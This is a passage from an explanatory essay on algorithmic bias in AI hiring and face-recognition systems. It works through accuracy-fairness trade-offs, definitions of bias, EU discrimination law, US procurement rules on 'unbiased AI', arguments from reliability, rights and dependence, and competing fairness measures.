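Now suppose the tool makes no mistakes. It shortlists all 500 qualified people in group A and all 300 in group B, and nobody else. Its selection rates, meaning the share of each group that it shortlists, are 50% and 30%. If the employer wants these rates to be equal, the tool has to make mistakes, either by rejecting qualified people in group A or by shortlisting unqualified people in group B.

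Let s be the selection rate for both groups, between 30% and 50%. The tool must then reject 1,000 × (0.5 − s) qualified people in group A and shortlist 1,000 × (s − 0.3) unqualified people in group B. These add up to 200 mistakes, whatever the value of s.

| Selection rate for both groups | Qualified people rejected in group A | Unqualified people shortlisted in group B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
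| 30% | 200 | 0 | 90% |
| 40% | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| 50% | 0 | 200 | 90% |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 90% in each case, so an employer that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer one to the other. But the errors affect different people. At 30%, 200 qualified people lose their chance of an interview. At 50%, no qualified person does, but recruiters have to interview 200 people who can't do the job.

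NIST accepts that this kind of analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not what to do about it. It says the choice depends on the values at stake, and that organisations should decide openly and be able to justify their decision. The European guidelines are similar. According to *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a policy brief on them by the think tank cep, the expert group wanted people to acknowledge conflicts between principles and settle them by "reasoned reflection", but never to weigh anything against human dignity. This is sensible advice, but two employers could both follow it and choose opposite ends of the table.

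The conflict is also less common than the example suggests, since real tools make mistakes that their providers could correct without hurting anyone. If the provider of the uneven tool raised its accuracy for the 40 applicants with foreign qualifications from 50% to 95%, the tool would be both fairer and more accurate overall, with its accuracy for all 2,000 applicants rising from 94.1% to 95%.

Accuracy also depends on what the tester counts as a correct answer. NIST uses the ISO/IEC definition of accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true", and in hiring the two may differ widely. Suppose the employer's records wrongly describe 100 capable people in group B as unqualified. If those are the 100 whom the tool shortlists at a selection rate of 40%, half of its 200 apparent mistakes are correct decisions. An employer with ordinary records should check them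 for such errors before concluding that equal outcomes would make the tool less accurate.

### Whether a system can fail

Critics say that lists like these are so general that almost any organisation can claim to follow them. In an article on the OECD's more recent due diligence guidance, AlgeriaTech News says that principles are "easy to sign and hard to operationalize". It notes that the OECD's principles, a similar UNESCO text and dozens of company charters have existed for years without producing consistent management practice.

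The documents themselves support this complaint. Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework* observes that NIST doesn't set technical requirements a system must meet to count as trustworthy. NIST's *Measure*, part of a companion guide, tells organisations to choose ways of measuring their risks, starting with the most significant, and to document any characteristics they will not or cannot measure. A provider could therefore follow this step without ever testing for bias, as long as it properly documented that it hadn't. The High-Level Expert Group on AI expressly declines to guarantee that a system assessed with its list meets the seven requirements.

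The usual reply is that the lists are general on purpose. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement because systems differ, and a limit that suits a spam filter may be wrong for a hiring tool. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, explains that the OECD's principles are non-binding so that governments can adapt them in their own laws. Legislators, standards bodies and buyers are supposed to supply the detail, as the EU is doing through the AI Act and its technical standards.

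Some of that work is under way. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes a July 2026 draft with guidance and templates for the documents that accompany AI systems. NIST plans to pass the final draft to an organisation that develops standards. A buyer can spot a page left blank in a template more easily than an omission in a general commitment to transparency. AlgeriaTech News makes a similar case for due diligence, since auditors can check whether a company has followed a procedure.

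The reply is fair, but it justifies the lists only as a starting point, and procedures and templates fill only part of the gap. A provider can fail them by not checking for bias or not recording what it found. But it could complete every page, report that its tool shortlists 95% of the qualified people in one group and 55% in another, and still comply.

It is also harder to add detail on fairness than on accuracy. Adel and colleagues say that many characteristics connected with accuracy and performance have universally agreed measures, but that ways of assessing newer characteristics, including bias, are not yet widely accepted. Someone has to choose the groups, the measure and the tolerance, meaning the largest acceptable difference between groups. If the tolerance were a five-percentage-point difference in accuracy between people with and without foreign qualifications, the uneven tool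 would exceed it by 40 percentage points.

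## What algorithmic bias is

Statisticians, engineers and lawmakers mean different things by "bias", so two people can agree on everything a shortlisting tool does and still disagree about whether it is biased.

In statistics, bias is the average error of an estimate, written E[θ̂] − θ, where θ is the true value, θ̂ is the estimate and E is the average over many estimates. Suppose four applicants all deserve a score of 70. One tool gives them 64, 76, 68 and 72, which average 70, so it makes random errors but has no bias. A second tool gives them 65, 66, 64 and 65. Its scores are more consistent, but they average 65, so its bias is −5.

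The ISO/IEC technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) defines bias more broadly, as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. Treatment includes predictions as well as decisions, so lower scores for women count as bias even if every shortlist stays the same. This definition is morally neutral and doesn't depend on a true value. A tool that sorts people could not work without bias in this sense, because it would have to give everyone the same answer.

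In its moral sense, bias is an unjustified disadvantage. The European Commission defined it similarly in 2021, as "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes". *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) uses that definition because the AI Act doesn't contain one.

The same tool can be biased in one sense and not in another:

| What the tool does | Misses the true value on average | Treats people differently | Disadvantages some without justification |
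|---|---|---|---|
| Scores everyone 5 points too low | Yes | No | No, if the employer lowers the threshold by 5 |
| Shortlists every qualified applicant and nobody else | No | Yes | No |
| Correctly predicts who will stay five years, and so shortlists mostly men | No | Yes | People disagree |
| Scores women 5 points lower than equally suitable men | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For testing, it helps to define algorithmic bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people, and unwanted bias as the part of that difference that someone judges to be unjustified. A tester can measure the difference, but someone still has to argue that it is wrong.

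ISO/IEC also use the phrase "unwanted bias", which they introduce as bias that the system's objectives do not include. This is too generous to whoever sets the objectives, because it leaves out bias that they intend. An employer may want to hire people without children because they are more likely to accept unpaid overtime. The resulting bias against parents is intended, but parents can still call it unjustified.

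### Random error and unfairness

A difference between groups is bias only if it is systematic. If a tool shortlists six of ten qualified men and five of ten qualified women, a single applicant accounts for the gap, and the gap may reverse with next month's applicants. If the same gap persisted over thousands of applicants, chance would be unlikely to explain it.

Random errors can also fall more heavily on one group. The uneven tool makes mistakes about the 40 applicants with foreign qualifications ten times as often as about everyone else. That difference is systematic, even though each mistake may look like bad luck.

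*Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) uses "bias" only for computer systems that discriminate both systematically and unfairly. A one-off fault that spoils someone's credit report is unfair but isn't bias, because it isn't systematic. A lender that consistently refuses people who don't repay their debts isn't biased either, because it has a relevant reason to refuse them.

ISO/IEC use "bias" for a system's inputs and components and "fairness" for its effects on people. They decline to define fairness because views of it vary with culture, generation and political opinion. In one of their examples, a university hires a far larger share of people with relevant qualifications than of people without them. The policy is biased in favour of qualified people, but most people would call it fair.

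### How bias gets in

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases by where they come from. Pre-existing bias comes from society and from the people who commission or build a system. One of their examples is a program that applied the British Nationality Act of 1981 and so reproduced its rule that a man was the father only of his legitimate children, while a woman was the mother of all of hers.

Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology and from the way designers work within them. For example, a flight-booking screen has room for only a few flights, so travel agents seldom book the ones the software ranks lower and puts on later screens. Emergent bias appears only once people use a system, when the users or the society around it no longer match what the designers expected.

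A shortlisting tool can acquire bias at several steps, beginning with the choice of what to predict. No record shows who is a "good employee", so developers have to choose something measurable, such as sales or length of service. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) takes this example from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. If the developers choose length of service, the tool will mark down groups whose members have tended to leave jobs sooner, however well they worked. It would do so even if it predicted length of service perfectly, with no statistical bias. A widely used American health-care algorithm had a similar problem because it predicted patients' costs as a substitute for their needs. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

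The next step is labelling the past examples. If the labels record earlier recruiters' decisions, the model learns to imitate those recruiters. Suppose they shortlisted 90% of the qualified people in group A but only 60% of those in group B. A tool that reproduced their decisions exactly would reject 50 of the 500 qualified people in group A and 120 of the 300 in group B. It would still be 100% accurate when checked against the recruiters' records. Something similar happened at St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1980s, where an admissions program based on past selections systematically disadvantaged women and ethnic minorities.

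Having little data about a group causes problems even when every label is correct. A learning algorithm that minimises total mistakes can reduce that total only slightly by judging a small group correctly. If it misjudged all 40 applicants with foreign qualifications, its accuracy over 2,000 applicants would fall by only two percentage points. The way people collect data can also leave a group underrepresented. Boston gathered pothole reports through a smartphone app called Street Bump, and Deman recounts that potholes were underreported in poorer areas, where fewer people owned smartphones. The opposite problem arises when managers watch one group more closely than others. They record more of its misconduct, and a model trained on their records may treat the group as more prone to misconduct.

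A model can also use stand-ins for a protected characteristic that developers have deleted from the data. An address can reveal race, and a career gap may indicate sex. Most stand-ins are unintentional, though a prejudiced developer could choose them to hide what the system is doing. ISO/IEC describe a CV tool that favours years of continuous service, which disadvantages carers who have taken time off. A similar tool might mark down casual workers for their many short contracts.

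The threshold determines how much a bias in scores matters. Suppose a tool scores women three points lower than men with identical CVs, and 20 of 100 qualified men score between 60 and 62. With the threshold at 60, all 20 pass, while the 20 women with matching CVs score 57 to 59 and fail. If no man scored between 40 and 42, the same three points would make no difference at a threshold of 40. An employer can therefore make a harmless bias harmful by changing the threshold.

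The last step is use in a new setting. A provider may have developed its tool on the CVs of graduates applying for office jobs, and an employer may then use it for warehouse jobs, where good applicants write quite different CVs. This is emergent bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense. (Deman uses the term more narrowly, for bias that arises when several AI systems interact and reinforce each other's patterns.)

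The people who use a tool can correct its bias or act on it. Recruiters who can override a score often don't, because people tend to trust automated advice too much. Deman cites a study of 30 physicians in which incorrect automated diagnoses cut the doctors' accuracy by more than half. Using a tool can also reinforce its bias through feedback. Police who follow a prediction to one neighbourhood make more arrests there, and the arrests seem to confirm the prediction. An analysis of one predictive policing system in Oakland, California, found that it would have targeted Black residents for drug policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

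An employer that can only submit CVs sees the combined result of all these steps. It may find that the tool scores women lower but not know whether the labels, a stand-in or something else is responsible. That finding is enough to decide against buying the tool, but the provider needs to know the cause to repair the tool.

### Discrimination in law

Discrimination is a legal category that only partly overlaps with bias. The EU's directives cover particular grounds, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. A tool that marked down everyone whose surname came late in the alphabet would be biased and probably unfair, but it would break discrimination law only if surnames were linked to one of the protected grounds. Conversely, a manager who rejects one woman because she is a woman discriminates against her, even if the rejection is not part of a pattern.

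Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Under EU law it doesn't require intent, as Meding points out, so a provider can't defend a tool that scores women lower by saying that nobody meant it to.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it.

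This is why a tool can discriminate by sex without any information about sex. Suppose group A consists of men and group B of women, and the provider removes names, titles and every other mention of sex from the CVs. The tool deducts 10 points for any career gap of more than a year, whether the applicant is a man or a woman. If 5% of the men and 30% of the women have such a gap, the deduction affects 50 men and 300 women, and lowers the average score by 0.5 points for men and 3 points for women.

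Whether that is unlawful depends on the job. An employer might justify the deduction for work that requires recent practice, but would struggle to do so for packing boxes. Deman criticises this test of justification as so open-ended that it creates legal uncertainty. She also notes that stand-ins make direct discrimination hard to establish, because it is not easy to show that the protected characteristic was decisive. The law can be stricter when a stand-in applies to only one sex. The European Court of Justice held in 1990 that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination.

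The uneven tool's poor accuracy for the 40 people with foreign qualifications isn't direct discrimination, because having a foreign qualification is not a protected characteristic. It may be indirect discrimination if most of them belong to ethnic minorities. Combinations of characteristics are even harder to classify. A tool might treat both women and older people well on average but mark down older women, and Meding reports that it is unsettled whether the Court recognises this as a distinct form of discrimination.

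The AI Act does not bring the concepts together. Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper that finds the Act mentions fairness in its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, but imposes no fairness requirement. The European Parliament proposed a fairness principle, but the final text left it out. Deman argues that the Act treats bias as a technical matter and leaves the assessment of discrimination to older laws. If she is right, an employer could lose a discrimination case over its use of a tool whose provider had met all the Act's requirements on bias.

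### Differences that may be justified

Some differences in treatment are right. Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia when haemoglobin is below 130 grams per litre of blood in men or 120 in women. A medical model that applies these limits treats the sexes differently, so it is biased in the ISO/IEC sense, but the difference should remain. If the model used 130 for everyone, it would wrongly label healthy women with readings in the 120s as anaemic. Equal treatment would serve women worse, so a definition of bias has to cover how well a system serves people as well as how it treats them.

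Treating people differently based on an attribute can be justified in one use but not in another. ISO/IEC give the example of age, which can be critical in choosing a medical treatment but unacceptable as a basis for choosing between job applicants.

A tool that favours a historically disadvantaged group is more controversial. ISO/IEC give the example of developers who build in a preference for one gender to compensate for its past underrepresentation in a profession, and they class the effect as positive. That classification is too hasty, because such a preference can correct an existing bias or introduce a new one. Suppose a tool has learned from old records to score women 5 points too low. Adding 5 points to every woman's score removes the error. Adding 8 gives women a 3-point advantage over equally suitable men. This might be defensible as a way of opening up the profession, but it is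 a new bias that needs its own justification.

Even the correction may be unlawful, since both adjustments depend on the applicant's sex. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by sex or race. EU law allows some measures in favour of an underrepresented sex, within limits. A provider would take less legal risk by fixing the labels that caused the error.

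A tool can also be equally bad for everyone. ISO/IEC gives the example of a policy that rejects all candidates. They call it unbiased because it makes no distinctions, but unfair to qualified candidates. The provider of such a tool could truthfully advertise it as free of bias between groups.

### Political slant

Since 2025 the US government has also used "unbiased" to describe the politics of language models. In July of that year President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order when they buy language models.

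The memo contains two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires the model to be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. This restriction on developers covers only intentional encoding, whereas the EU's rule on direct discrimination does not depend on intent.

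Agencies must write the principles into new contracts for language models, whatever the intended use. National security systems are exempt, although the memo encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. An agency that wants more evidence can ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as tests with pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model to argue for a tax cut and then against it, and compare the answers. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

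This sense of bias concerns viewpoints, while the others at issue in hiring concern groups of people. A single document can use both kinds. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, defines algorithmic bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes" and mentions the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably. It also requires contractors to follow the two principles. A vendor who promised the department an "unbiased" model would need separate evidence that the model was politically neutral and that it treated groups fairly.

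The wording of the rules is still changing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, issued its own contract clause in autumn 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that, after criticism, the agency mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content".

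The clause took effect on 19 October, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Later that month, the Pentagon issued guidance to its own buyers in support of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

Political slant becomes bias against people when a system judges them by their politics. If the shortlisting tool deducted points from applicants who had volunteered for a particular party, it would be slanted in the American government's sense and would also treat a group of people worse. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on political opinion, though lawyers disagree about how far the Charter binds private employers.

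## Why a trustworthy system must be free of unwanted bias

The published frameworks include fairness among their requirements for trustworthy AI. Three arguments support including it, based on reliability, people's rights and their dependence on the system. According to these arguments, a tool that is right about most applicants, keeps their data secure and never breaks down still does not deserve trust unless it is also fair. Which differences between groups are objectionable depends on the argument.

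### The argument from reliability

A system deserves a person's trust only if it works for that person. A biased system works worse for some group, so it does not deserve that group's trust, even if it deserves everyone else's.

The best-known example comes from face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photo whether someone is male or female. They collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type. In spring 2017 the products misclassified these shares of each group:

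| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

Buolamwini and Gebru warn that a company could use the figures in the top row to argue that its product was ready for sale. Poor photos do not fully explain the gap. Among the South African members, whose photos were the most consistent, Microsoft's product misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

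All three companies soon released new versions. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Both products had also become more accurate overall. Amazon's product, which the original study did not cover, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. Those versions are long out of date, but Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that differences between groups persist in the latest American government tests of face recognition.

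The argument's first premise has to be about likelihood, because no system works in every case and nobody knows in advance whether it will work in theirs. A system deserves a person's trust only if it is likely enough to work for people like them. But everyone belongs to many groups, and the error rate can differ between them. A darker-skinned woman could have taken Microsoft's error rate to be 6.3% (everyone), 10.7% (women), 12.9% (darker-skinned people) or 20.8% (darker-skinned women). For women with the darkest of the six skin types, MIT News reported error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% for two of the three products, which is little better than guessing. The sensible choice is the narrowest group that contains enough people to give a meaningful figure, though people in very small groups may have no such figure.

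The second premise has a weakness too, because a system can work worse for one group than for another and still work well for both. Microsoft's product made more mistakes about lighter-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men, but its error rate for those women was only 1.7%, so they could reasonably have relied on it. The argument from reliability therefore supports a minimum standard of performance for every group, but not equal performance.

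The argument also does not cover a system that selects groups at different rates without making more errors for one of them. If the shortlisting tool makes no mistakes, it shortlists 50% of group A and 30% of group B and works correctly for every applicant, so anyone who objects to the difference needs another argument.

It can be hard to tell from real data which kind of difference is present. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied four million job applications screened by one company, pymetrics. At about one in ten of the positions they could assess, the company's models recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-recommended group, a warning sign under American guidelines. The researchers did not measure whether the models' scores predicted performance at work, so their figures show unequal selection but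 not whether the models made more mistakes about Black applicants.

### The argument from rights

Starting from rights makes unequal selection easier to criticise. A trustworthy system respects the law and people's basic rights. A system that puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage violates them, so it is not trustworthy, however accurate it is.

The first premise is open to doubt, because someone can be trusted to do a job that is against the law, like Kelp and Simion's trustworthy gang member. Laws can also be unjust. Where the law bars women from certain jobs, a tool that rejected every woman who applied for them would comply with it. The mention of basic rights deals with unjust laws. The reply to the gang member example is that a company that advertises a product to the public as "trustworthy", without saying what it can be trusted to do, invites people to think that it will not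 wrong them. This reply works less well for a provider that promises only to judge nine in ten CVs correctly.

The second premise depends on the word "unjustified". If a delivery job really requires a driving licence, a rule that rejects everyone without one is lawfully justified. The argument from rights then gives no reason to object, even if the rule excludes more of group B than of group A.

That justification applies to only one use of the tool, so the provider cannot obtain one justification for all its customers. It can also lapse, because EU law requires such a rule to be necessary, and an employer would find that hard to show once another rule picked equally good drivers with a smaller difference between the groups. A lawful rule may also hide unlawful or careless mistakes. If the tool fails to recognise foreign licences, it rejects people who meet the requirement, and the argument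 from reliability applies to them.

The law can change. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on disparate-impact liability, the American rule under which an employer can be liable for a neutral practice that disadvantages a group. Bommasani and colleagues say its effect on employment law remains unclear. If rights meant only legal rights, a tool could become trustworthy just because a government repealed a rule. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to appeal to moral rights, and people disagree about those even more than about the law.

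The argument from rights therefore supports a wider conclusion than the argument from reliability, because it is an objection to unjustified differences in selection as well as in error. But applying it requires first deciding which differences are justified.

### The argument from dependence

Job applicants cannot inspect the tool that scores them, can rarely choose another, and find its scores hard to contest. People who cannot protect themselves from a system's mistakes need the people who build and use it to protect them. Many employers may also use the same tool, so a single bias can keep one person out of many jobs. The provider and the employer should therefore remove unwanted bias before the tool scores anyone.

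Even regulators can find it hard to learn how such systems work. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, said that nobody had told it about bias in the face-search algorithm used by police, despite its regular contact with the Home Office. A person whom the algorithm wrongly matches has much less chance of finding out about the bias.

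The effect of repetition can be large. Suppose the shortlisting tool accepts 95% of the qualified people in group A and 55% of those in group B, and everyone applies for similar jobs at ten employers. If all ten employers use this tool with the same settings, they all reject the same 135 of the 300 qualified people in group B, and the same 25 of the 500 in group A. If they instead use ten unrelated, equally biased tools, a qualified person in group B has a 0.45¹⁰ chance of being rejected by all ten, or about 0.03%, so this would probably happen to none of the 300.

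Real employers fall between these extremes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that the more components hiring systems share, the more alike their decisions will be. The pymetrics data support this. Applicants play computer games, and pymetrics builds models for each client that turn the results into a recommendation. It reuses the results for any application in the next 330 days, so one poor performance can count against someone for most of a year. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent invented applications to 108 large American companies. There, rejection by every company applied to was about as common as it would be if each company decided independently.

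Rejected applicants have some ability to go elsewhere. When 495 pymetrics models scored 939 applicants, every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But an applicant would have to try about 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Applicants who pass a model must then also get past a human recruiter.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a more fundamental objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If every company uses the same ranking and each hires one person, the first company takes the top candidate and the second takes the runner-up, so rejection by one company does not mean rejection by all. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not the companies share an algorithm. In their example, two companies choose among three candidates, and every ranking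 is equally likely. A given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, or one third in both cases. They add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, because the outcomes depend on a single ranking.

Hedden and Raghavan are right about the number of people excluded, but an argument about bias concerns which people are excluded. They accept that if every available algorithm ranks some group last, sharing one algorithm is certain to shut out the group it ranks last when jobs are scarce, whereas using several may give every group some jobs. They also describe conditions under which separate algorithms carry the greater risk. So sharing an algorithm is worse when that algorithm is badly biased, but not in every case.

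*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports a claim by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair even if the algorithm is highly accurate overall. This claim concerns more than bias, because it would protect an unlucky individual as much as a group. Dependence is a reason for the provider and the employer to look for unjustified differences before the tool is used, and to look more carefully the more employers share it, but it does not determine which differences are unjustified.

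### Whether accuracy and legality already cover it

A sceptic might accept all this and still say that a separate requirement to be free of unwanted bias is unnecessary, because an accurate and lawful tool already meets it. Overall accuracy is not enough, as the example of the 40 applicants with foreign qualifications shows. But if "accurate" means accurate enough for every group, it covers everything that the argument from reliability supports, and discrimination law covers many of the unjustified differences in selection.

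Suppose a hiring tool is equally accurate for every district. It correctly predicts that people who live in poor districts far from the office will leave the job sooner, and it rejects most of them. The EU's equality directives do not cover poverty, so they do not forbid this unless the districts also differ in something the directives do cover, such as ethnic origin. Many people would still call the rejections unjustified for a job that takes only a week to learn.

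Making the absence of unwanted bias a separate requirement also makes someone check for it. Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths guideline. The larger differences appeared only when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately. A company that checked only its overall figures could honestly have believed that it had no problem.

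### Zero bias, or less bias than people

The British government said in a Home Office *Summary* (2025) of tests on the police algorithm that it wanted "to remove bias in facial recognition algorithms entirely". A common alternative is to require only that a system be less biased than the people it replaces.

There is a strong case for the lower standard of requiring a tool only to be less biased than the people who now make the decisions. Suppose an employer's recruiters shortlist 90% of the qualified people in group A and 60% of those in group B, while a new tool would shortlist 90% and 80%. Refusing the tool because of its ten-point gap would deny an interview to 20% of the qualified people in group B, so the employer has good reason to use it. But it would still be false to advertise the tool as free of bias, because qualified people in group B would remain less likely to be shortlisted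 than those in group A.

Human decisions are also hard to use as a benchmark. Bommasani and colleagues mention that the earlier experiment found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions, while the pymetrics models disadvantaged Black applicants at 10.6%. Comparing these figures directly would be unfair to pymetrics, because the experiment used equally strong invented applicants, while real applicants may differ in relevant ways, and because some of the companies in the experiment probably used algorithms too.

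A widely used hiring tool may do more harm than individual recruiters, even if its bias is no worse than their average. Ten recruiters have different prejudices, so a candidate rejected by one may get past another, but if all ten use the same tool, it can reject that candidate every time. This is a reason to hold a shared tool to a stricter standard than any single recruiter.

It is better to compare a tool with the best available alternative, which may be another tool, than with the recruiters it replaces. If one version shortlists 90% and 88% of the two groups and another shortlists 90% and 80% at the same price, the recruiters' record is a poor reason to choose the second. If that record were the standard, an employer whose recruiters were very prejudiced could justify buying a very biased tool.

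The aim should still be zero unwanted bias, because any amount of it is by definition unjustified. But no test with a limited number of CVs can prove that a difference is exactly zero, so testers need a tolerance. Providers should not use that tolerance to justify keeping a bias they know about and could remove. If a provider finds that its tool deducts one point from every woman's score, it should remove the deduction even if the effect on shortlists falls within the tolerance.

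### Whether other strengths can make up for bias

British police have already had to decide whether a system's usefulness can compensate for its bias. They use a face-search algorithm to compare images of unknown people with about 19 million photos taken in custody. According to the Home Office, the algorithm finds a match in over 99% of searches when the right person is in the collection. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The algorithm's success at finding the right person does not help a woman whom the police wrongly suspect because of a false match.

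Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches producing a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

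The chiefs treated bias as one harm to weigh against others, such as the loss of leads, some of which might have solved serious crimes. Officers are supposed to check every match, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But the checks were weaker than they seemed. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) describes an official inspection that found some investigators did not know a match was not evidence, and some acted on matches without enough further enquiry.

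Weighing harms and benefits like this can be a reasonable way to decide whether to use a system, but it doesn't establish that the system deserves everyone's trust. Leads in other cases do not make the algorithm any more reliable for Black women. The argument from rights allows some weighing, since a legitimate aim can justify a disadvantage, but extra accuracy elsewhere cannot justify a disadvantage that has failed that test. A system must therefore at least be free of unwanted bias to be called trustworthy without qualification. Police who decide that a biased system is worth using should describe it as useful despite its bias.

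A trade-off may also be specific to one product and absent from its replacement. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the algorithm chosen to replace the old one has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant variation between demographic groups.

A minimum requirement that only limits the difference between groups can be met by treating one group worse. The provider of the tool that shortlists 95% of the qualified people in group A and 55% of those in group B could close the gap by making the tool reject more of group A. At 55% for both, the tool would reject another 200 qualified people, and nobody in group B would gain. An employer can rule this out by requiring the tool to shortlist at least 85% of the qualified people in each group, with a difference of no more than five percentage points between the groups. The original tool fails both conditions, and the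 version that shortlists 55% of each group fails the first.

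## What "no bias" can mean when measures conflict

Suppose the provider improves the shortlisting tool until it shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both group A and group B. The results still differ because 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group A are qualified, compared with 300 of the 1,000 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, shortlisted | 400 | 240 |
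| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified, shortlisted | 50 | 70 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 450 | 630 |
| Share of applicants who get onto the shortlist | 45% | 31% |
| Share of the shortlist who are qualified | 89% | 77% |

The provider can point to the equal error rates and call the tool free of bias. An applicant from group B can reply that the tool shortlists 45% of group A and only 31% of group B. A recruiter may object that 23% of the shortlisted applicants from group B can't do the job, compared with 11% of those from group A. All three have their figures right, and no tool could satisfy all of them with these applicants.

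### Five measures of fairness

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that an applicant is qualified, Ŷ = 1 means that the tool shortlists the applicant, and G is the applicant's group.

Selection rates are equal if P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). People who favour this measure, also called statistical parity or demographic parity, usually believe that ability is spread evenly across groups, or would be if society had treated them fairly, and that opportunities should be too. A tester can calculate selection rates without knowing who is qualified, which helps if the employer's records of this may be unreliable. But an employer could equalise the rates by shortlisting the best 310 people in group A and choosing 310 people from group B at random.

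True positive rates are equal if P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). Qualified people in both groups then have the same chance of an interview. Researchers often call this measure equal opportunity, and it reflects the idea that people who can do the job deserve an equal chance to show it.

False positive rates are equal if P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B). In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, so the measure prevents one group from getting more undeserved chances than the other. Equal false positive rates matter more when a positive result leads to a penalty. If a court uses a tool to identify dangerous defendants, equal false positive rates mean that defendants who are not dangerous run the same risk of being labelled dangerous, whatever their group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses the term "error rate balance"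 for a tool with equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Equal false negative rates are equivalent to equal true positive rates, since the two rates add up to 100% within each group.

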